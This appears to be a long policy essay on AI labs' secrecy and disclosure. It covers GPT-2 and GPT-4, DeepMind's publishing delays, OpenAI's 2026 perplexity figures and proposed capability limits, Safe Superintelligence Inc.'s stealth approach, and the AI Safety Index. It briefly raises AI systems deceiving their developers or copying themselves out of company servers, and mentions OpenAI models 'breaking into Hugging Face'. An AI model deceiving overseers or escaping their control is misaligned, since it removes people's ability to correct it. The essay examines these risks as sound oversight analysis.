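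Software flaws score well on these tests because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Flaws in other fields can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system. A paper on how to make a virus is even worse if nobody can make a vaccine.

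GPT-2 had no patch either. OpenAI's best defence was a program that detected about 95% of the full model's text, which the company said was not accurate enough to use alone. Suppose a website receives a million posts, GPT-2 wrote 10,000 of them, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would flag 9,500 of GPT-2's posts and 49,500 written by people, so people would have written more than four in five of the flagged posts. If the detector were right 99.9% of the time, the bottom of the range OpenAI thought a working system would need, people would still have written about one in eleven.

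Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that openness probably brings smaller security benefits in AI than in computer security. They left out the other benefits of publication, including faster science and more public control over science, so they did not conclude that AI researchers should publish less.

They also recommend that researchers ignore the possibility that someone else will soon publish the same result, and ask what they would want the whole field to do. If every lab assumes its rivals will publish anyway, none will hold back. But this recommendation is harder to accept than the others, because a lab that follows it alone gives up the benefits of publishing without keeping the result secret. It works best where labs can see what others are doing, as they partly could in 2019.

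A lab can apply the same questions to its safety approach. Publishing an organisation chart would not help anyone misuse a model, but a detailed description of the filter that blocks harmful requests may help someone get around it. OpenAI accepted this risk when it published its GPT-2 detector, noting that it would help some people evade detection. So there is a good case for withholding the details of some safeguards. However, the framework deals mainly with deliberate misuse. When the danger is that developers will lose control of their own system by mistake, there is no attacker to exploit published criticism, and a critic who finds the mistake helps everyone.

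### GPT-4 and the competitive reason

In March 2023 OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size and design, the hardware and computing power behind it, the training data and the training method. OpenAI gave both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models as its reasons.

That month Sutskever, by then chief scientist and later a founder of Safe Superintelligence Inc., told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason for secrecy as competition, but that he expected this to change. GPT-4 had been hard to develop, he said, and many companies wanted to do the same thing. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research openly, because AI would become so powerful that releasing it to everyone made no sense. This was less of a reversal than it sounded, given what he had written in 2016.

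So a senior figure at the company had confirmed that competition was the main reason for withholding these details. The safety reason may still have been genuine, but it can't have been the fear of misuse that OpenAI described in 2019, because spammers and fraudsters have no use for GPT-4's parameter count. Only organisations able to spend many millions of dollars on their own models could use such details, and most of them are competitors.

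The remaining argument is that secrecy protects the public by keeping less careful developers behind. By this argument, a lab that considers itself the careful one needs secrecy to protect both the public and its market position. OpenAI could sincerely hold both motives and never have to find out which one it was acting on.

Outsiders can still look for situations where the two motives would lead to different decisions. A lab worried only about safety would have less reason to withhold something once several other developers had it. When OpenAI released more of GPT-2, one reason it gave was that more groups could train similar models. A lab worried about competitors would have little reason to keep details from reviewers who don't compete with it. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to give further technical details to some outside parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition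 and safety against the scientific value of openness.

Alongside the GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI published a long account of the risks it had tested for and the steps it had taken to reduce them. In effect, it withheld the methods that made the model powerful but shared the results of its safety tests, much as it had suggested in its Charter.

Training data is a harder case, because a company may not know what it would be disclosing. In Brodsky's *Cracking the 'Empire of AI'*, the journalist Karen Hao says even OpenAI doesn't always know what is in its training sets, which are too large to check by hand. Brodsky attributes the end of data sharing both to this problem and to commercial competition. Researchers at Stanford found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had already used to train commercial image generators. It took years to find them, but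 outsiders could not have searched a private dataset at all.

### Google DeepMind's limits

Google DeepMind, one of OpenAI's main competitors, had a long record of publishing its research. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers there, that the company had made publishing much harder. It had introduced a six-month delay for generative AI papers it considered strategically important, and researchers had to persuade more colleagues before publishing.

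A six-month delay in publishing is easier to defend than permanently withholding details about GPT-4. The delay protects a product while the information is most valuable, and other scientists can eventually read and check the work.

The researchers also said the company was reluctant to publish results that made Gemini, Google's model, look bad. If so, part of the policy protected the company from what Bostrom calls an embarrassment hazard, the risk that disclosure will harm its reputation. Outsiders often most need the results about a model's weaknesses. The researchers spoke anonymously, though, and a person close to DeepMind said the company does not block papers about security vulnerabilities.

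### What a competitor could use

A company can make a serious case that parts of its safety approach are trade secrets. A lab may spend years and a lot of money developing a method like RLHF, and a competitor who reads about it gets it for nothing. In most legal systems, a trade secret also loses protection once its owner publishes it, so a lab that discloses too much has no legal remedy.

Test results have commercial value too. If a company publishes a list of its model's failures, competitors can mention them to its customers, and may look safer if they publish nothing themselves. A competitor that knows how much a safeguard such as monitoring adds to OpenAI's computing costs can also estimate what OpenAI has to charge. If a careful lab loses its customers this way, a less careful one may replace it.

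This case is strong for training data, code and the exact method for training a model to behave well. It is weaker for detailed test results, because most of the disadvantage comes from being the only company to publish them and would disappear if every company had to report the same tests.

Competition also justifies less secrecy about safety methods than it first appears to. If a competitor copies a safeguard, the public is safer, and OpenAI committed itself in the Charter to getting other developers to adopt safety research. OpenAI therefore can't count the copying itself as a harm, though it can still count the money it loses. It could often recover some of that money by selling or licensing the safeguard, or by delaying publication, as DeepMind does with its strategic papers.

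Trade secrecy is a very weak reason to withhold goals, governance and conditions for stopping. A stopping condition does reveal when a lab might pause, but a company that wants its rivals to pause too has good reason to share it.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki that gave the company's main internal measure of how its models had improved since GPT-3.5. Labs usually treat such information as a trade secret, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

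A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity measures how well those probabilities fit real text that the model has not seen in training. If a model could always narrow the next token down to ten equally likely options, its perplexity would be 10, and if it always predicted the right token with certainty, its perplexity would be 1. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. For a text of N tokens,

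log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came first, and so on. A lower number means better predictions.

The figures below are for OpenAI's own internal code. The perplexity column assumes natural logarithms, which are usual for this measure.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
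|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model that OpenAI tried on open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | New capabilities he can't predict |

The differences look small, with the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rising from about 37% in the first row to 47% in the third. Pachocki stresses that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score.

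He also lists the measure's weaknesses. Developers use different test data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't capture improvements that come after the initial training, such as teaching a model to reason before it answers. No model can reach zero on the log scale, because some text is unpredictable, and nobody knows the lowest possible score.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the perplexity score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, so perplexity did not measure most of the improvement. The score began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2.

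### What the disclosure cost

Pachocki wrote that publishing the figures "took some consideration" because they give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. A week later, on 30 November, Altman and Brockman made the same point in *People must remain in control of the future*, describing the figures as competitively sensitive.

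The figures show competitors how fast OpenAI is improving and that its recent gains came partly from better initial training, which had seemed to stall. Pachocki attributes the rapid progress of 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and computing. A rival considering a similar investment now has evidence that it can work, and Ord considered this kind of evidence one of the most important nuclear secrets. But the figures don't show how OpenAI achieved the gains, so a rival would still have to do the research.

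Mowshowitz's post includes the argument that the data can't be very commercially sensitive, since OpenAI released it. That doesn't quite follow, because a company may accept a real loss for something it values more. The release shows only that OpenAI expected to gain more than it lost, and OpenAI has not said how large it thinks the loss is.

The loss may also be smaller for OpenAI than for others. A company with impressive figures can attract customers, investors and staff by publishing them, while a company that is behind would reveal its weakness. OpenAI also gets to propose a standard based on a measure it already uses and on test data that most rivals don't have.

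Microsoft, which has access to that data, soon reported a score of 0.819 for its own model, MAI-2 Base. One company's disclosure thus prompted at least one other, although Microsoft is a close partner of OpenAI as well as a competitor. Mowshowitz urged Anthropic to follow but thought it might have to wait until mid-December. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and American securities law makes it risky to release new figures soon afterward. This legal reason for silence is temporary and unrelated to safety or competition.

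By Bostrom's reasoning, OpenAI started with a difficult kind of disclosure, because its figures measure capability, and openness about capability can make a race worse. A lab that considers its stopping conditions too commercially sensitive to publish should explain why publishing them would help rivals more than OpenAI's figures do.

In OpenAI's statement of 30 November, Altman and Brockman also complained that they increasingly make important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, and they said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". If several labs are willing to slow down but each keeps its conditions for doing so private, they may all keep going because none of them knows that the others are willing.

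To solve this, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other tests, and not exceed each one until they can show their safeguards are good enough. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. Pachocki suggested that one possible milestone would be a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relayed Reuters' observation that the chief scientist's essay did not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it. Altman and Brockman did not settle these points either, and they gave no score at which OpenAI would stop. OpenAI most likely has not decided on one, because it wants the industry to choose the limit together. But without a score,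 rivals can't tell when OpenAI would stop, and OpenAI says it needs to know the same about them.

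## Safe Superintelligence Inc., 2024–2026

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), which Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, is the leading stealth lab, meaning a company that does AI research for years while publishing little or nothing about its methods. Investors have given it billions of dollars to build a safe superintelligence, but its public account of how it will make one safe consists of a few sentences and some remarks Sutskever made in interviews. OpenAI has explained several times why it withholds some of its work. Sutskever, who predicted in 2016 that OpenAI would become less open, has explained much less about SSI.

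### Founders, money and staff

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after taking part in a failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. In June he announced SSI with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple. They chose the name to reflect the company's purpose (Hetzner, 2024).

In its founding statement, which is also its home page, SSI called itself the world's first "straight-shot" lab, with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". A straight shot means building superintelligence without releasing weaker products on the way. SSI planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure that "our safety always remains ahead". It also said its business model insulated safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressures.

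SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024, at a $5 billion valuation, and about $2 billion more the next year. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, put the new valuation at $30 billion, while Sutskever later gave $32 billion. SSI then had about 20 employees and no product.

SSI has no customers, but its investors will eventually want a return. In the November 2025 podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever*, Dwarkesh Patel asked how SSI would make money. Sutskever said that it was focusing on research and that the answer "will reveal itself". By August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, some investors, including the venture firm Sequoia, were thought to be pressing him to show progress towards a product. Globes gave no source, so this is weak evidence. But SSI's protection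 from commercial pressure depends on its investors' patience, and it has published no terms obliging them to be patient.

Gross left on 29 June 2025. In a message to staff and investors, posted on SSI's website as one of its *Updates* (2025), Sutskever announced that he was now chief executive and Levy was president. The technical team would continue to report to Sutskever. He also mentioned rumours that other companies wanted to buy SSI. He later told Patel that Meta had made an offer, that he had refused it, and that Gross "in some sense said yes". Gross went to Meta, and by Sutskever's account nobody else from SSI did.

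Patel suggested to Sutskever that a founder would be unlikely to leave a company that was making many breakthroughs. Sutskever answered that the move had given Gross a lot of money in the near term. Both explanations are plausible, and nobody outside SSI can examine its research to judge between them. Gross's departure also shows a limit of secrecy, since one of SSI's three founders, who knew its early plans, was now working for a competitor.

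### Phones in a cage

JNS also relayed reports that interview candidates had to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks mobile and Wi-Fi signals, and that SSI discouraged employees from naming it on their LinkedIn profiles. Sutskever told associates that he wasn't using the methods he had used at OpenAI and had found a "different mountain to climb", but he didn't publicly say what his new approach was.

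These are sensible precautions for a small company whose main asset is an idea, because a visitor could photograph a whiteboard and a rival could use LinkedIn to find people to hire. But the precautions only protect technical work and the people who do it. SSI could keep every one of them and still announce what test result would make it stop training a model.

### What SSI has published about safety

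SSI has issued very few public documents, and fewer still that mention safety:

- **The founding statement, June 2024.** SSI treats safety and capabilities "in tandem", as technical problems to solve through engineering and scientific breakthroughs, and will keep safety ahead.
- **The updates page.** In December 2025 it had two entries, one about the $1 billion and one about Gross's departure. The only reference to safety is a promise to "keep building safe superintelligence".
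- **The joint press release with Nvidia, July 2026.** It describes the aim of SSI's research as a powerful and "robustly aligned" AI.

None of these is a safety framework or safety case, and none reports a test. *Ilya新模型要来了*, an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, noted in August 2026 that SSI had published no research in two years. *Safe Superintelligence*, a page by the investor Sequoia, repeats SSI's slogan and adds nothing about safety. News coverage up to early December 2026 doesn't mention any further safety document, though reporters might have missed a short notice on SSI's site.

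It is hard to say what would break SSI's promise that safety will remain "ahead". For one thing to be ahead of another, there has to be some way of comparing them. SSI might mean that it will test safeguards for each new system before training it, that it will solve the main theoretical problems first, or only that it will try not to build anything it can't control. An employee who thought that safety had fallen behind would need to know which of these SSI had promised. SSI could define "ahead" in a paragraph without revealing how it trains its systems.

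### The case for building in private

Neither SSI nor Sutskever has published a full defence of the company's secrecy. They have defended the "straight shot", the decision not to sell weaker products, but secrecy is a separate decision. An organisation can publish its research without selling products, as university departments do.

The best case for SSI's model therefore has to combine what the company has said with what outsiders can infer:

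| Argument | Stated or inferred | What it gives SSI a reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| Products would draw SSI into a race | Stated by SSI and Sutskever | Release no weaker products |
| Basic research needs time and focus | Stated by SSI and Sutskever | Release no weaker products, write fewer papers |
| Rivals would copy the methods | Partly stated by Sutskever | Withhold methods |
| A release would reveal what is possible | Inferred from Sutskever's remarks | Withhold some capability results |
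| Keeping methods secret protects the public | Inferred from his 2016 email at OpenAI | Withhold methods |

Sutskever told Patel that companies competing in the market face difficult trade-offs, and that it is nice to "come out only when we are ready, and not before". SSI has not promised customers a model by a certain month, a commitment that may tempt a company to shorten testing.

He also argued that having no products lets a small lab compete. Other companies raise far more money, but much of their computing power goes to answering customers' requests, and much of their staff's time goes to sales and product features. Patel objected that OpenAI reportedly spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever replied that larger companies divide their computing power for experiments among many projects, and that a lab doesn't need the biggest computer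 to show that a different idea works. Researchers built AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the current boom in AI, on two graphics processors. The experiments behind the transformer, the design most language models now use, needed no more than 64.

This gives SSI a strong reason to keep its methods secret, although Sutskever didn't draw that conclusion himself. If a small group can test an idea with little computing power, a larger company that hears about it can test it too and then build the finished system on a much bigger computer, which would take away SSI's only advantage.

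When Patel asked why people learn so much better than AI models do, Sutskever said he had many opinions, but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely" and this was one of them. He blamed "circumstances". He didn't say whether he was worried about competitors, dangerous information, or both. His 2016 email shows that he has long seen a safety reason for not sharing the science.

Sutskever also gave a reason to think a release could leak information even if SSI kept its method secret. Patel suggested that once a company released a system that learned the way people do, rivals would see how to build one. Sutskever thought they would know that "something different is possible, and that is information", but not how to build it. Ord made the same point about the atomic bomb. SSI has already revealed a little of this information by announcing that it has research worth scaling up.

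### What Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel

The interview is the fullest public account of SSI's thinking, and in it Sutskever was less committed to the straight shot than SSI was on its website. Asked whether it was still the plan, he said "Maybe". He saw a lot of merit in avoiding day-to-day competition, but he said SSI might change course because superintelligence could take a long time to build and because there is value in having the best AI out in the world where people can see it.

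To explain the second reason, he said that someone may find an essay about what AI will do interesting, but that watching an AI do it is a completely different experience. "Communicate the AI, not the idea," he said. Over the previous year he had come to put more weight on releasing AI incrementally and in advance, because even most people who work on it can't imagine how powerful it will become. He added that this might affect SSI's plans.

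Patel also objected to the straight shot because he couldn't think of another kind of engineering in which people made a product safe mostly by thinking about it. Aircraft crash less often than they did decades ago, and the Linux operating system has fewer obvious bugs, because people used them and fixed the failures they noticed.

Sutskever answered that any plan, even a straight shot to superintelligence, would involve a gradual release, and that plans differ only in what comes out first. He compared superintelligence to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but is eager to learn, and who could become a programmer or a doctor by working as one, rather than to a finished mind that already knows every job. He said that releasing it would involve a period of trial and error.

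This partly answers Patel, since SSI could start with a few users and watch what happened. But the first aircraft could kill only the people on board and those below them. If SSI's first release can learn any job faster than a person, an early mistake could be much harder to correct than one in a weaker model. Gradual release also makes testing harder because the system keeps learning. An evaluation before release would cover only the 15-year-old, and a year later users would be relying on a system that had learned a great deal since. Any safety case would have to cover how the system learns as well as how it behaved when tested.

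Sutskever said that companies should aim for an AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically". He thought this might be easier than making an AI that cares only about humans, because the AI would itself be sentient. People seem to understand others with the same parts of the brain they use to understand themselves, and he thinks human empathy for animals comes from this. An AI might come to care about other beings in a similar way. He offered this as a case someone could make, without experimental support, and it assumes that such an AI would be sentient, which is disputed.

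Patel pointed out that if AIs are sentient, most sentient beings will eventually be AIs, possibly trillions of them. An AI that cared about all sentient beings equally might give humans very little weight. Sutskever accepted that his criterion might not be the best one, but he wanted it on a short list of ideas that companies could use when the time came. He also recognised that even if a sufficiently powerful system single-mindedly pursued a sensible goal, people might not like what it did.

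For that reason he wanted to cap the power of the strongest superintelligence, though he wasn't sure how. A year later OpenAI gave a similar reason for the limits it proposed, arguing that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. A cap would work only if several companies accepted it, so a lab that favours one gains little by keeping the details secret.

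### How much of a safety approach is this?

Sutskever has publicly described part of SSI's goal. The company wants its first superintelligence to care about sentient life, people, democracy, or, as he put it, some combination of these. This leaves much of the goal undefined, because the options conflict. For example, an AI that cares about all sentient life might close every slaughterhouse against the wishes of most voters.

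SSI has published no conditions for stopping. Sutskever is chief executive and the technical team reports to him, but outsiders don't know whether anyone can overrule him on safety. Investors may have some power to do so, but SSI hasn't said how much. It also hasn't said whether anyone on the board has the job of representing the public. Gross's departure made this lack of information more important because it left Sutskever in charge of both the company and the research.

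Sutskever did begin an argument for safety in the interview. He thinks that today's models generalise much worse than people, meaning that they do badly in situations unlike those in their training. He suggested that this may also be what makes alignment difficult. A model may learn human values from examples and then fail to apply them somewhere new. He asked what would happen to alignment if models generalised as reliably as people do, and said that nobody can answer this yet.

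That would explain why SSI works on safety and capabilities together, since the same discovery might improve both. It is also the best reason for SSI to keep its safety methods secret. If the same method makes a model keep its values and learn faster, SSI can't publish the safety advance without also publishing the capabilities advance.

But better generalisation isn't enough for safety. A person can understand other people's values perfectly, even in new situations, and use that understanding to manipulate them. SSI would need a further reason to think its system would adopt good values as well as understand them, and critics could examine that reason without knowing the training method. Patel asked twice what distinguished SSI's way of making superintelligence go well. The first time, Sutskever said he had some promising ideas and wanted to find out whether they were right. The second time,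 he said SSI had a different technical approach. His first answer was modest and probably accurate, and it suggests that in late 2025 SSI had a research programme rather than a finished safety plan, in which case it had less to hide than its secrecy implied.

Several of his statements count against secrecy. He predicted that fierce competitors would start to work together on safety, and said that companies would need to find ways to talk to each other. He also wanted a shared list of goals. SSI could do all of this privately, but no such collaboration is publicly known. He guessed that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. On that forecast, outsiders would have years to find faults in SSI's goal and its conditions for stopping if the company disclosed them. The forecast doesn't show that SSI should also release its methods, since Soares thought a long wait made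 it more dangerous to publish research ideas.

His remark about essays concerned how hard it is to convey in words how powerful AI will be. It doesn't justify SSI's lack of a published safety plan, because a reader can notice that a plan has no condition for stopping without feeling that power. People who saw an impressive system would also learn very little about whether its developer could control it.

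### What Nvidia saw

On 27 July 2026, SSI announced a long-term partnership with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. In the joint press release, Nvidia (2026) said that it had made a "substantial investment" and that access to its new Vera Rubin computers would let SSI increase its computing power about tenfold. The companies would also work together on Nvidia's current and future hardware. Neither disclosed the size of the investment, but several outlets have reported $5 billion. Reports of SSI's total funding differ. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* gives $8 billion, citing *The Economist*, while Globes gives $7 billion.

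According to the release, Nvidia made the deal after "obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research". The release doesn't say who had access, for how long, or what they saw, and it doesn't mention a safety review. It quotes Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, praising Sutskever's past discoveries and looking forward to new ones.

Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* argued that Nvidia would not have invested so much in SSI unless it was reasonably certain that the research was leading somewhere. The investment is some evidence of that, but less than it seems. If success would make Nvidia's stake worth 20 times what it paid, a 5% chance of success would be enough to break even on average. Nvidia also sells the computers that SSI needs, and Globes thought Nvidia would probably get its money back through those sales.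 Nvidia could therefore benefit from the deal even if SSI's main idea failed.

An investor in Nvidia's position wants to know whether the idea works in small experiments, whether it is likely to work better with more computing power, whether rivals can copy it, and what the company might one day be worth. A safety reviewer would have different questions:

- Does the system still do what its developers intend in situations unlike those they tested?
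- How would SSI notice if the system were deceiving it?
- What result would make SSI stop, and who could insist on stopping if Sutskever disagreed?
- Could someone steal the system, or could it copy itself out of SSI's computers?
- How would SSI keep it safe while it went on learning from its users?

The two reviews overlap a little. Both would examine whether SSI's models generalise better, and an investor doesn't want to own part of a company that causes a disaster. But Nvidia can lose only the money it invests, so it can accept a risk that would be unacceptable to people who have no stake in SSI but could be harmed by a disaster. Nvidia may have asked some of the safety questions anyway, but if so, neither company has published the answers.

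The deal weakens one possible excuse for secrecy, that SSI's research is too sensitive for any outsider to see. SSI has now shown some of it to Nvidia, which also funds competitors such as Thinking Machines Lab, another new AI company led by a former OpenAI executive. If SSI could do that safely, it could presumably do the same with a few safety researchers who have no commercial interest in SSI or its rivals. It may have done so privately, but nothing public suggests it.

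The extra computing power also changes what outsiders should expect from SSI. In 2025 the company was trying out ideas and could reasonably say that it didn't yet know what its safety plan would look like. Its decision to increase its computing power tenfold means it now thinks an idea is ready to scale up. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said in the release. Before starting, SSI should have been able to say what it would measure along the way and what would make it pause.

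### The model rumoured for August 2026

In early August, Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in SSI, wrote that he had just got access to a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year, but he didn't name the developer. 机器之心 collected these and other hints pointing to SSI, including an unverified rumour that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training.

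Globes reported that the model could apparently update its weights while reading a document, whereas today's models keep new information only until a conversation ends. Some of the experts it cited expected this to make the model safer, but Uri Eliabayev, an AI consultant, said there was no guarantee or proof of that. He said constant learning might change the model's nature in unexpected ways, but neither he nor those experts described a safety test.

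SSI doesn't appear to have released the model. News coverage up to early December 2026 contains no confirmed release, and Singh's October account of SSI doesn't mention one. SSI therefore published no safety documents for it either. It may have delayed the model to make it safer, found that it didn't work well enough, or never planned to release it in August. Baker and Casado both had a financial interest in SSI's reputation, so their enthusiasm isn't good evidence that a model was nearly ready.

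Some rumours said that investors and their friends were already testing an SSI model. If so, SSI had in a sense released it, but with no public record of who had access or what went wrong. Companies that sell models usually publish at least something about their risks at launch. A lab that only shares a model privately never has a launch, and SSI's lack of revenue may also keep it outside some disclosure laws.

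### SSI among the newer labs

SSI is the most prominent of the startups that investors call "neolabs", which put long-term research ahead of immediate profit. Researchers and investors generally believed there were dozens of them, according to a January 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint as *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*. Flapping Airplanes, whose founder had no near-term plans to make money, raised $180 million that month. Humans&, which wants AI to help people collaborate, raised $480 million.

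*The Economist* counted 29 neolabs founded over two years, as Singh reported in October 2026. Together they had raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product, and slightly more than half had published code, often as research demonstrations. Like most of these labs, SSI has released no product, and like nearly half, it has published no code. But it has raised far more than is typical. If the $23 billion includes Nvidia's reported investment, SSI has received about a third of it.

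Most neolabs don't claim to be building superintelligence safely, so their silence about a safety plan matters less. Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati founded in February 2025, contrasts with Safe Superintelligence because it has become fairly open about its products. The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* reports that when the company released the model in November 2026, it described the training in general terms and listed faults, including wordiness, mistakes in using tools, and a heightened sensitivity to requests about mental health and safety. The company planned to publish the weights only after outside testers had finished examining the model for dangers.

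That comparison is somewhat unfair to SSI, which can't list the faults of a model it hasn't released. Thinking Machines also isn't trying to reach superintelligence in one step. Conjecture is a fairer comparison, because it too works on alignment and has strict rules about secrets. But it has said publicly that it has investigated Cognitive Emulation, an approach that aims to limit what an AI system can do and make it reason in ways that people can follow. Outsiders can ask whether such limits would hold, or whether a system built that way could compete with others, but they can't yet ask anything as specific about SSI.

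## The AI Safety Index and what outsiders can infer from silence

SSI has published so little about safety that anyone grading its plan would have almost nothing to read. Graders of the larger AI companies have a milder version of this problem, because each company decides what to tell them, and they have to choose whether to count a missing answer as a bad one. Economists have studied the same choice in ordinary markets, where a buyer has to work out why a seller hasn't mentioned quality. Their answer depends mostly on how much disclosure would cost the seller.

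### How the AI Safety Index works

The latest edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), grades nine companies. FLI is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, including current harms, governance and information sharing. They relied mainly on public documents and also sent each company a 35-question survey.

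Seven outside experts then graded the companies, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, who founded an institute for AI safety in Beijing. Each panellist gave letter grades in the areas they knew well, and FLI averaged them. The panel used absolute standards, so every company could fail. Panellists could weight the indicators however they liked, and FLI keeps their individual grades confidential. Confidentiality protects frank judgement, as labs say private meetings do, but readers can't see how far the experts disagreed.

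The area closest to a superintelligence plan is "existential safety", which covers preparation for extreme risks from systems that match or exceed human abilities. Its four indicators are the company's strategy, its monitoring of models in internal use, its safety research, and its support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six (Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) got an F. In the previous edition, from December 2025, the top three each got a D.

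The panel said that even these three companies had "no explicit safety strategy". They scored higher than the others because of their research and their support for outside researchers. So the D+ doesn't mean that the experts read a complete plan and found it poor. A company can raise this grade by publishing technical work without publishing a strategy, even though the case for secrecy is strongest for technical work and much weaker for strategy.

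A company's existential safety grade has little effect on its overall score, because it is only one of six areas. Anthropic got a D+ there, worth 1.3 points. With an F, its overall score would have fallen by about 0.2, from 2.66 to 2.44, and it would still have come first. The existential safety grade is therefore a better guide than the overall score to whether a company has a plan for superintelligence.

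### What the graders do with blanks

FLI admits that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor strategy when companies control what they disclose. It partly avoids the problem by choosing indicators on which there is enough evidence to tell companies apart. For example, it doesn't grade how much a company spends on protecting its model weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose this. It also has to assume that official statements are true, since it can't check them.

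A company that leaves the remaining questions blank usually gets a low grade. The panel did not entirely agree about this when assessing governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some experts found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower there. All three companies got an F. FLI has acknowledged the effect before. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) attributed the gap between the leaders and the rest partly to limited disclosure.

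Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the 2026 survey. xAI had answered the previous one, so its silence is a little more informative than that of a company that has never taken part, just as Flerov learned something from American physicists' silence because they had published before. Silence can also mean different things in different countries. An earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) acknowledged that it scored companies on norms of self-governance and information-sharing that are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. The institute now gives its expert panel a summary of the relevant Chinese rules, which helps them judge whether a Chinese company's silence is unusual.

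The AI Safety Index doesn't grade SSI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) mostly selects companies that have released the most capable models, using a public leaderboard from April 2026. A lab attempting a straight shot to superintelligence has no released model to rank, so SSI avoids a failing grade by releasing nothing. But FLI has already made an exception for DeepSeek, which was outside the top ten when FLI chose the companies. FLI kept it in for one more edition because of its "sustained investment toward superintelligence-level research". All of SSI's investment is of that kind, so the same reasoning would support including it.

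### Transparency scores since 2023

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford and several other universities, measures openness more directly. It scores 13 developers on 100 indicators covering topics such as training data, risks and environmental impact. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025.

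The fall in the average score overstates the actual decline. According to the project's own page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time. Two of those companies, xAI and Midjourney, got only 14 points each. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 45, still well below 58, but nobody can say how much of the remaining difference comes from the stricter indicators.

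Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney shared no information about their training data, the risks of their models or how they reduce those risks. It concludes that a company's openness depends mainly on how much the company values openness, not on industry-wide incentives. This is some evidence against the claim that competition forces every company to keep quiet, because companies selling similar products disclose very different amounts. But some companies may also have more to lose from disclosure because their secrets are more valuable.

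A low score here is also weak evidence about a developer's safety plans, because a developer that stops describing its training data loses points even if it publishes the conditions under which it would halt development.

### Do the scores reward paperwork?

Both indexes depend heavily on what companies write, so a company could score well by publishing a long safety framework that it ignores, while a careful company that wrote nothing down would fail. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* warns that FLI's scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs. OpenAI came second in the Index the same summer its models broke into Hugging Face.

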